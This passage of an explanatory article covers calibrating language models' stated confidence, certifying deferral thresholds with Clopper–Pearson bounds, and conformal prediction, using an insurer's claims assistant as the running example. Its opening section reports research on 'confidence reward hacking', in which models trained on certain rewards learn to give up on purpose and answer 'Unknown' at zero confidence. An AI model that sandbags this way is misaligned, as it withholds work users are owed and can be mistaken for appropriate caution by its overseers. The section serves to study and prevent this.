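Whatever the weight $k$, the best report is $c = p$, so the reward still favours honesty. With an honest report, the model earns $p - k\,p(1-p)$. For weights 1 and 2, this becomes

$$k=1:\ p^2, \qquad\qquad k=2:\ p(2p-1).$$

The model can also write an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as gibberish, and report a confidence of zero. Its report is then perfectly accurate and its reward is 0. With weight 1, an honest attempt always earns more than that on average. With weight 2, an honest attempt at a claim with a 40% chance of success earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the deliberate mistake earns. In general, for a weight $k$ above 1, an honest attempt earns more on average only if its chance of success $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/k$.

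Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The incentive comes entirely from the training reward, so the model needs no stake in what users do with its answers. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward scheme that favours honest reports gives no incentive to fail on purpose if and only if, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This is because the best expected reward changes with $p$ at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at confidence $p$, and this difference never shrinks as confidence grows. With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so $k$ must not exceed 1.

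A Brier penalty without any reward for accuracy also fails the test. So does an accuracy reward combined with an ordinary logarithmic score, which gives a right answer $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-c)$. Under that scheme, an attempt has a positive expected score only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

### Testing the prediction

Damani and colleagues tried hackable rewards but found no concrete evidence of hacking. Tan and colleagues found such evidence when they trained small open-weight models with a wider range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath, and on HotpotQA-Modified, where the model answers questions from a set of documents with two missing.

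| Reward | Can failing on purpose pay? | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | No | 53.1% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy, Brier weight 2 | Yes | 0.0% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy, log score weight 1 | Yes | 0.0% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy, log score weight 0.19 | Only at very low confidence | 53.3% | 31.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
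| Accuracy, Brier weight 1 | No | 51.1% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | No | 33.1% | 31.7% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory best. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the chance of success is more often below 50%. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A developer who looked only at calibration could mistake this for appropriate caution, although the model might have answered a fifth of the hard questions correctly.

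On DeepMath, the hackable rewards did more damage than the theory implies. The model could solve about half of the easy problems, so many should still have been worth attempting. Yet its accuracy fell to almost nothing. Perhaps it learned to give up in general before it could distinguish the problems where giving up earned more reward. On BigMath, by contrast, a Brier weight of 2 did hardly any harm, even on hard problems. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model discovers the loophole.

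The log score with weight 0.19 (exactly $1/\ln 202$) also did no visible harm. It fails the test only for chances of success below 1 in 203, so few questions offer anything to gain, and limiting the confidence to values above that point closes the loophole entirely. Most of the rewards that pass the test kept accuracy near the accuracy-only level on every dataset. The Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, also passes, but its accuracy was close to the baseline only on the other datasets and fell well short on DeepMath. Its penalty grows without limit as a wrong answer's confidence approaches 100%, which may have made training unstable.

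Sound rewards can also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier penalty is the same for a report 10 points too high as for one 10 points too low, but Tan and colleagues construct other sound rewards that penalize one more than the other. In most of their tests, rewards that penalized overconfidence less produced more overconfident models, and the accuracy-only reward produced the most overconfident models. An insurer for whom a wrong payment costs ten times as much as a review might prefer a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

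### What a sound reward leaves undone

A reward can only affect the confidence values that a model states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the training signal for each value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 95% in 99 of 100 answers, the training signal for 40% is weak, no matter how well 40% would score.

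The same work trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted its confidence among a few common values until the average was right. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%. This would leave the insurer with the worse of the two problems, because recalibration can't improve the AUROC.

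The proposed remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, so the average over all 50 responses is still 60%. Training uses equally many examples for each target value so that the model learns to state low numbers. From wrong responses, it learns only the confidence, not the reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, with similar accuracy.

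Training on examples can, however, damage a model's other abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only "solve" or "delegate", using labels from the models' earlier attempts, the models kept on average 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. The labels then described abilities the models no longer had. Reinforcement learning on the same labels preserved about 100% of the original performance. If a supplier retrains an insurer's assistant to improve its confidence estimates, the insurer should therefore measure again how many claims the assistant gets right, as well as how well it predicts which ones it will get right.

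## Recalibrating the number and certifying a deferral threshold

An insurer that can't retrain its assistant can still correct the assistant's confidence numbers afterwards. *Recalibration* passes each raw number through a function that an analyst has fitted on a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled cases held back for this purpose. This doesn't change the model or its answers.

Three functions are standard. Two of them work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. They turn the result back into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single positive number $T$:

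$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. *Platt scaling* fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big).$$

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular formula for the relationship between confidence and accuracy. It fits a step function $g$ that never falls as confidence rises, chosen to minimize $\sum_i (g(c_i) - y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, was often the most effective method for image and document classifiers.

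Fitting the first two functions to the insurer's 1,000 claims by maximum likelihood gives $T = 1.33$ for temperature scaling, and $a = 0.82$ and $b = -0.16$ for Platt scaling:

| Reported confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 54% | 50% |

Isotonic regression matches the observed shares exactly, so its calibration error on these claims is zero. This doesn't show how well calibrated it will be on next month's claims, because the function also fits any chance variation in the data, and its 50% estimate is based on only 100 claims. Evaluating any of the three functions requires separate test cases.

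Isotonic regression can also erase distinctions between confidence levels. If 78 of the 100 claims at 60% had been right, a higher share than at 80%, isotonic regression would have given all 400 claims at those two levels the same 75.75%. A deferral rule could then no longer treat them differently.

### Why recalibration adds no discrimination

Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. For every threshold $t$, $c_i \ge t$ exactly when $g(c_i) \ge g(t)$, so a rule that applies $t$ to the raw numbers handles the same cases as one that applies $g(t)$ to the corrected numbers. The answer rate and selective risk depend only on which cases the rule handles, so recalibrating with $g$ doesn't change the trade-off between them. It doesn't change the AUROC either.

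The insurer's assistant can handle 60% of claims with 10% errors, 90% with 15%, or all of them with 18.5%. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (as long as its slope is positive) can't improve any of these combinations or add a fourth, but they do let the insurer treat the threshold as a minimum accuracy. If cheaper reviews raise the threshold to 0.92, the insurer would defer the top group based on its corrected confidence of 90%, but would have let the assistant act based on the raw 95%.

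Temperature scaling has a further limit, which Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves and tests. Suppose a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. All its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by $T$ leaves them positive, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%. Since the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy,

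$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

at every temperature. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22.4% of questions in one test, which puts the floor at 0.276. The best temperature reached 0.283. Another, Gemma3-1B, had an ECE of 0.687 on a different test. Temperature scaling brought it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030, because the offset $b$ can carry a confidence across the 50% line.

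The floor arises when temperature scaling is applied to only a single stated number. An image classifier like those of Guo and colleagues has a score for each of $K$ classes, so dividing all the scores by a high temperature can bring the top probability down to $1/K$.

### Measuring calibration without being misled

The measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is almost never zero. Suppose such a model reports about 80% confidence on 1,000 cases, and an analyst sorts them into 10 bins of 100. The share of correct answers in each bin will typically differ from the average confidence by about 3 percentage points, so the ECE will be about 0.03. With 50 bins of 20 cases, it would be about 0.07. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, this upward bias becomes negligible in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

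Using very few bins creates the opposite problem, because positive and negative errors can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. As a compromise, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a version that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, which would be 10 for the insurer's sample. It also compares bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

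When a language model states round numbers, its measured ECE can depend on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a general-knowledge test differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's answers came with a confidence of 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly reassigned many of them at once. With so few distinct values, an analyst can drop the bins and compare accuracy with confidence at each value, as in the insurer's table.

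*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. In the simplest version, the analyst uses one part to predict whether the model's confidence is too high or too low at each confidence level. The analyst then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy on the other part, counting a gap as positive if it has the predicted direction and negative if it doesn't. Predicting the wrong direction can only lower the expected result, so noise biases the estimate downward. That error is safer for a buyer who wants proof that a model is miscalibrated, but a buyer who wants proof of good calibration should also ask for a confidence interval.

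*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that always reports high confidence gets a deceptively low ECE on tasks where it is usually right. It would fail badly on harder cases because its confidence would stay high.

The insurer's corrected numbers show how an overall figure can hide errors within groups. After isotonic regression, the 300 claims at 75% have no overall gap. But if they are the mixture described earlier, 75% is 15 points too low for the 200 motor claims and 30 points too high for the 100 flood claims. The gap for flood claims is about six standard errors, so 100 claims are enough to detect it if someone checks flood claims separately. The insurer should list the groups before it sees the results, because with enough groups some will show a large gap by chance.

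### Selective prediction

Recalibration helps the insurer choose a threshold, but it gives no assurance about the error rate above it. That is the subject of *selective prediction*, the study of models that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a model as a pair. A classifier $f$ gives answers, and a selection function $g$ equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it declines. With a loss $\ell$ of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise,

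$$\text{answer rate} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner could bring the selective risk to zero. They assumed that a known collection of classifiers contains a perfect one. The learner keeps every classifier that fits all the training data and answers only when all of those classifiers agree. Since the perfect classifier is among them, the learner never makes a mistake. If the collection is finite, the share of cases the learner declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the collection is infinite, the learner may have to decline everything, even when the classifiers are as simple as straight lines.

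No perfect classifier exists for insurance claims, so the insurer has to accept some errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that any rule must then defer. If a model errs at rate $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, the best conceivable rule defers only wrong answers, and it still has to defer at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

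of all cases. For the insurer's assistant, with 18.5% errors and a target of 10%, this is 9.4%. The assistant actually has to defer 40% of claims to get down to 10% errors, and the difference is the price of its weak discrimination.

### Certifying a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to find a threshold with a guarantee for a network that someone has already trained. The user names a target risk and a small probability $\delta$ of being wrong about it. With a fixed list of thresholds, the procedure has four steps:

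1. Before looking at any labels, list the candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration cases that the rule would handle, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate of the cases above that threshold.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit does not exceed the target. If there is none, certify nothing.

The limit in the third step is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the value $b$ that solves

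$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher, so few errors would be even less likely. Therefore, if the threshold is fixed in advance and the cases are drawn independently from the population the rule will serve, the true rate exceeds the limit in at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration samples.

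With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so certifying a risk of $b$ takes $n = \ln\delta / \ln(1-b)$ cases, rounded up. For 95% assurance, $\delta$ is 0.05:

| Target risk | Error-free cases needed, one threshold | Error-free cases needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

These counts include only cases above the threshold, so a rule that defers half of all cases needs twice as many labels. A single error raises the first number from 29 to 46.

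The last column is higher because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. If each of 20 unsafe thresholds had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice the thresholds share most of their cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds keeps the overall chance to at most $\delta$, however the results are related, because the overall chance cannot exceed the sum of the individual ones. In the error-free case, testing 20 thresholds exactly doubles the requirement before rounding.

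Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search to test fewer thresholds, only about 13 for 5,000 cases. They applied it to a network that classified 93.5% of small photographs correctly. With $\delta$ at 0.001, the method certified an error rate of at most 1%, and the network still answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0%. Their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search chooses later thresholds based on earlier results. Testing a list of thresholds fixed beforehand avoids this problem.

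Another option is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first failure. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains why this needs no correction for multiple testing if the order and the target are set beforehand. A false certificate requires the first unsafe threshold in the sequence to pass, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

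The procedure can fail, though, if it tests the thresholds in a bad order. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), on suppressing false alarms in intensive care, reports that an earlier version certified none of 45 combinations of data and risk target. It began at the strictest threshold, where the rule suppressed no alarms in most runs. With no cases to count, the upper limit is 100%, so the first test failed and the procedure stopped. *I-CALM* (2026) starts from several places in the sequence and divides $\delta$ among them, which gives each a larger share than dividing it among all the thresholds would.

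An implementation can easily lose the theory's guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves its theorem with $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds. Its published algorithm omits the division, which the paper justifies by fixed-order testing. But fixed-order testing requires stopping at the first failure, and the algorithm checks every confidence value in the calibration set and keeps the most permissive one that passes, so neither the theorem nor fixed-order testing supports the guarantee.

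Taking the threshold from the data raises a smaller problem. If the threshold is set to one calibration case's confidence, that case is always on the boundary, so it is not a random draw from the cases above it. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) leaves that case out of the count. Including it is safe if errors are at least as common at the boundary as above it, which is usually true when confidence is informative.

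The choice of bound can determine whether any threshold is certified. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit than Clopper–Pearson, $k/n + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, but even with no errors it needs 150 cases to certify an error rate of at most 10%, and almost 15,000 to certify 1%. Dong and Shinnou compared the two on trivia questions with a target error rate of 5%. For Qwen2.5-14B, no threshold met the target under the Hoeffding limit in any of 100 random splits of the data. Under the Clopper–Pearson limit, one did in every split, and the model could answer 62% of the questions.

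### The insurer's certificate

The assistant reports only three values, so the insurer has three thresholds to test. With $\delta = 0.05/3$, its sample of 1,000 claims gives these limits:

| Threshold | Claims handled | Errors | Observed risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 60 | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 135 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% | 21.3% |

The insurer can certify a risk of 20% while handling 90% of claims, or 15% while handling 60%. But it needs a stricter target, because its break-even point is 0.88, so acting costs less than deferring only if the risk is below 12%. The observed risk of 10% is low enough, but the limit of 12.9% is too high. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, with the full 5% for the first, would lower the limit to just over 12%, which is still too high.

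More labels would solve this. If the insurer labelled 5,000 claims and found the same proportions, it would have 300 errors among 3,000 claims at the top level and a limit of 11.2%, which is low enough to certify the threshold of 0.95 at a risk of 12%. It could not expect to certify a risk of 10% however many claims it labelled, because the assistant's true error rate at the top level seems to be about 10% already.

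### Eleven small models

Shen's study, published in August 2026, applied the whole sequence to language models small enough to run on a laptop. Eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For each pair of model and question set, the study used 200 questions for calibration and 1,271 (ARC) or 617 (TruthfulQA) for testing. The 22 pairs produced 25,168 predictions in total.

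Shen first had to repair TruthfulQA. In the version Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

In the table, each ECE column gives the value before and after Platt scaling.

| Model | ARC: right | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
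|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 → 0.022 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 → 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 → 0.091 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 → 0.116 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 → 0.015 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 → 0.059 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 → 0.026 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 → 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 → 0.033 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 → 0.071 | 0.629 |
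| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 → 0.070 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 → 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 → 0.040 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 → 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 → 0.027 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 → 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 → 0.030 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 → 0.088 | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 → 0.031 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 → 0.091 | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 → 0.051 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 → 0.085 | 0.640 |

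Platt scaling lowered the calibration error in 21 of the 22 pairs, to about 0.02 in the best cases. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, was already well calibrated, and a correction fitted on 200 questions made it slightly worse. In eight pairs, the best temperature reached the upper limit of the permitted range, as the theory predicts for models that are confident and mostly wrong. By the published figures, five of these eight came within a percentage point of the theoretical floor and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, although Shen reports that all eight came within a point.

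The raw numbers were better calibrated in larger models because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every pair.

The AUROCs stayed between 0.468 and 0.655, so even well-calibrated confidence scores were little help in choosing which answers to trust. After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of only 0.022 on ARC, but it got two-thirds of the questions wrong, and its confidence barely distinguished its wrong answers from its correct ones.

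Shen then looked for thresholds with a certified risk of 20%, using the Clopper–Pearson limit with $\delta$ at 0.05, divided by the number of distinct confidence values. Only three pairs passed:

| Model and questions | Answer rate | Error rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a target of 10%, none passed. The study used the same 200 questions to fit the Platt function and choose the threshold. This would normally be a mistake, but it does no harm here because Platt scaling preserves the order of the raw numbers, so the groups of questions to test are the same before and after fitting. The same reasoning doesn't apply to isotonic regression, which uses the labels to determine which levels to merge and in this study reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3.

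### What a refusal means

Shen considers it useful for a procedure to refuse to return a threshold, since one that always returned a threshold would lead to the deployment of unfit models. Dong and Shinnou likewise argue that when a target can't be met, the problem is the model and its confidence signal, not the procedure. Both views are partly right, but a refusal can also mean that the calibration set was too small.

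With a 10% error target, as in Shen's study, and 20 thresholds to test, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions passes only if it makes 8 errors or fewer (4%). Qwen2.5-14B had an 8.2% error rate on the ARC test questions, so its true error rate is probably below 10%, but an 80% chance of certifying this would require roughly 3,500 calibration questions. More labels are unlikely to help Llama3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, because it was wrong on half the questions and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.519).

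Certification also depends partly on which questions happen to be in the calibration sample. At the 20% target with 20 thresholds, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions can make up to 24 errors and still be certified. Gemma3-12B received no certificate, even though it was right more often on the ARC test questions than Qwen2.5-7B. A model with Gemma3-12B's test error rate of 10.8% would make more than 24 errors in about a quarter of calibration samples.

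*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate's *availability* as the chance of obtaining it and shows how to compute that chance in advance. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors in $n$ handled cases that still allows a certificate. If the true error rate is $r$, the availability is the probability that a binomial variable with $n$ trials and error rate $r$ is at most $e^*$. For a target error rate of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate at 95% assurance requires 179 handled cases.

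Certifying more groups at once only slowly raises the number of cases needed per group. With $\delta$ divided among them, 5 groups need 287 cases each, 50 need 450 and 500 need 600. The distance between the true error rate and the target matters far more. For 50 groups, raising the true rate from 5% to 9% increases the requirement from 450 cases each to 13,407.

A group with too few cases to certify can be merged with others. Priye and colleagues found that choosing the mergers by estimated reliability could raise the share of traffic with a certificate, but some of these mergers combine categories that a user needs to keep separate. Forbidding mergers across meaningful categories cut that share by 17 to 25 percentage points in one set of tests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes a hierarchy of groups from the user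 and moves up a level when a small group can't be certified. An insurer with too few flood claims could certify storm claims as a whole, but the certificate would give no guarantee for flood claims alone.

At the insurer's own refusal threshold of 12%, an 80% chance of a certificate requires roughly 2,200 claims at the top level, or about 3,700 labelled claims in all. Adjusters review every claim until the certificate is issued, producing 10,000 new labels a week, so enough labels should accumulate in less than a week. However, adjusters err on 2% of claims. If their errors are independent of the assistant's, the two will disagree on 11.6% of top-level claims even though the assistant is wrong on only 10%, and this difference alone could block the certificate. Carefully rechecking the disagreements would remove most of the excess.

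A series of refusals should also make the insurer suspicious of a later success. The procedure limits how often someone obtains a false certificate, not what share of certificates are false. In Dong and Shinnou's tests, Vicuna-13B failed to certify a 5% risk on common-sense questions in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%. An insurer that tries again every month until a threshold passes would have the same problem unless it divided $\delta$ among the attempts.

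### Giving up some assurance for a higher answer rate

Several recent methods handle more cases by giving a weaker guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson procedure guarantees that at least 95% of calibration samples lead to a safe threshold or to none. The recent methods instead control the risk on average over calibration samples, so some samples may produce thresholds whose risk exceeds the target, as long as the average does not.

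A method called LEC (linear expectation constraints) aims for this weaker promise. It accepts the most permissive threshold at which

$$k \le \alpha n - 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target risk. For the insurer's top level and a target of 12%, the right side is 71 and there are only 60 errors, so LEC accepts the threshold that the Clopper–Pearson limit rejected. At 10% it would allow 59 errors, and the insurer misses by one.

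*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEC can fail to keep even the weaker promise. In its counterexample, which has 25 calibration cases and a target risk of 20%, the exact risk is 20.8%. This happens because LEC chooses the most permissive threshold that passes, which favours thresholds that passed by luck. The excess is small and the example is artificial, but it is enough to show that LEC does not guarantee the target.

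Their repaired method uses one set of labels to certify a cautious threshold with a safety margin. It can then use a second set to extend the threshold to less confident cases, but only as many as the margin can cover if they add errors. On common-sense questions with a 20% error target, this extension raised the share of questions Qwen2.5-32B answered from 67.3% to 77.5%, with 7.8% errors. Under LEC, the model answered nearly all the questions with 16.0% errors, also below the target. On trivia questions, the repaired method could certify very little for the weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of them, compared with 34.7% under LEC. Standard high-probability tests let models answer more questions than the repaired method did in 51 of 60 comparisons, so there is little reason yet to accept the repaired method's weaker guarantee.

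Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, take a middle course. Their rule requires a condition like LEC's to hold at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, which excludes thresholds that pass only because of a local run of luck. The guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning that it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows and promises nothing for a particular size. They compared methods on questions about short passages, with Llama-3.1-8B, a target of 15% and 100 random splits:

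| Method | Answer rate | Average error rate | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate, no correction | 55.8% | 16.6% | 67% |
| LEC | 45.8% | 14.8% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 42.6% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 35.4% | 12.6% | 3% |
| Hoeffding | 30.1% | 11.1% | 1% |

Some of the splits exceeded 15% by chance, since a threshold with a true risk of 14.5% will sometimes have a measured risk above 15% on a finite test set. More calibration data reduced the share of splits above the target under Lin and Dong's rule from 26% with 100 calibration questions to 12% with 1,500, averaged over two models.

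Lin and Dong's rule let the model answer 7 more questions in every 100 than the Clopper–Pearson limit did. Whether that is worth the extra risk depends on how often the user sets a threshold. If a company calibrates hundreds of thresholds, each for a small stream of cases, the good and bad ones can average out. An insurer that sets one threshold and uses it all year relies on a single calibration sample, and if that sample is misleading, the excess errors continue every week until someone notices.

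## Conformal prediction: guarantees on answer sets and error rates

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. Its standard guarantee is an error rate that holds on average over calibration samples. The basic form replaces the model's single answer with a *prediction set*, without adjusting the model's confidence. The set is a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses, called the *coverage*.

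### Building a prediction set

Suppose the insurer's assistant also has to name the cause of water damage: burst pipe, storm, flood or wear. It gives each cause a probability, and the insurer wants sets that miss the right cause on at most 10% of claims. The insurer has 200 labelled claims that the assistant did not see in training. *Split conformal prediction*, the most common version, has four steps:

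1. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher the worse an answer fits the case. A standard choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct cause for each calibration claim.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of claims and $\alpha$ the permitted miss rate. Here $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, which rounds up to the 181st smallest score. Call it $\hat{q}$.
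4. For a new claim, list every cause whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the set contains every cause with a probability of at least 15%. A claim with 70% for burst pipe, 18% for storm, 8% for flood and 4% for wear gets a set containing burst pipe and storm. A claim with 93% for flood gets a set containing only flood. If the probabilities are 30%, 28%, 25% and 17%, the set contains all four causes.

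The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration claims and the new claim could swap places in order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. Imagine computing the score of the new claim's correct cause, which nobody knows yet, and ranking it among all 201 scores. Without ties, each of the 201 ranks is equally likely. The set contains the correct cause exactly when the rank is 181 or lower, so

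$$P(\text{set contains the correct cause}) = \frac{181}{201} \approx 90.05\%.$$

The 180th score would give 89.6%, just short of the target, which is why the formula uses $n+1$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof, which does not depend on the quality of the model. If the assistant's probabilities were random numbers, the sets would still contain the right cause 90% of the time, but most would list all or nearly all of the four causes.

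The same steps work for quantities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a version that uses the distance between prediction and outcome as the score and returns the interval $\hat{f}(x) \pm \hat{q}$. If the 181st smallest of 200 past errors in estimating repair costs is 400, an estimate of 2,300 becomes a range from 1,900 to 2,700. This simple score gives every claim a range of the same width, however unusual the claim is.

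The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases. With nine claims and a 10% miss rate, the formula selects the largest of the nine scores and the coverage is exactly 90%. But this is an average over all the sets of nine claims the insurer might have drawn, and any one set has a 13% chance of giving coverage below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee for every sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. It recommends guarantees that hold for the particular calibration set in use. With 200 claims, coverage still falls below about 86% for one calibration set in twenty. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, the insurer can use the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st.

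### Acting when one answer is left

Under a simple oversight rule, the system acts when the prediction set contains exactly one answer and otherwise escalates the case to a person. The system acts on a wrong answer only when the set misses the correct one, which happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all cases. If the person never errs, the error rate over automatic and human decisions together is therefore also at most $\alpha$.

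In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) build a system of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. It acts on the model's answer when the set excludes the opposite answer. Each time a person decides an escalated case, the system learns where the model and people disagree and applies the correction to similar cases. This complicates calibration because the model changes and the labels come from cases that the system chose to send to people. The system therefore recomputes the scores as the model changes and weights past cases by how likely it was to request their labels. Zhang, Luo and colleagues prove that, at any fixed time, the probability that the final decision is wrong is at most the chosen target.

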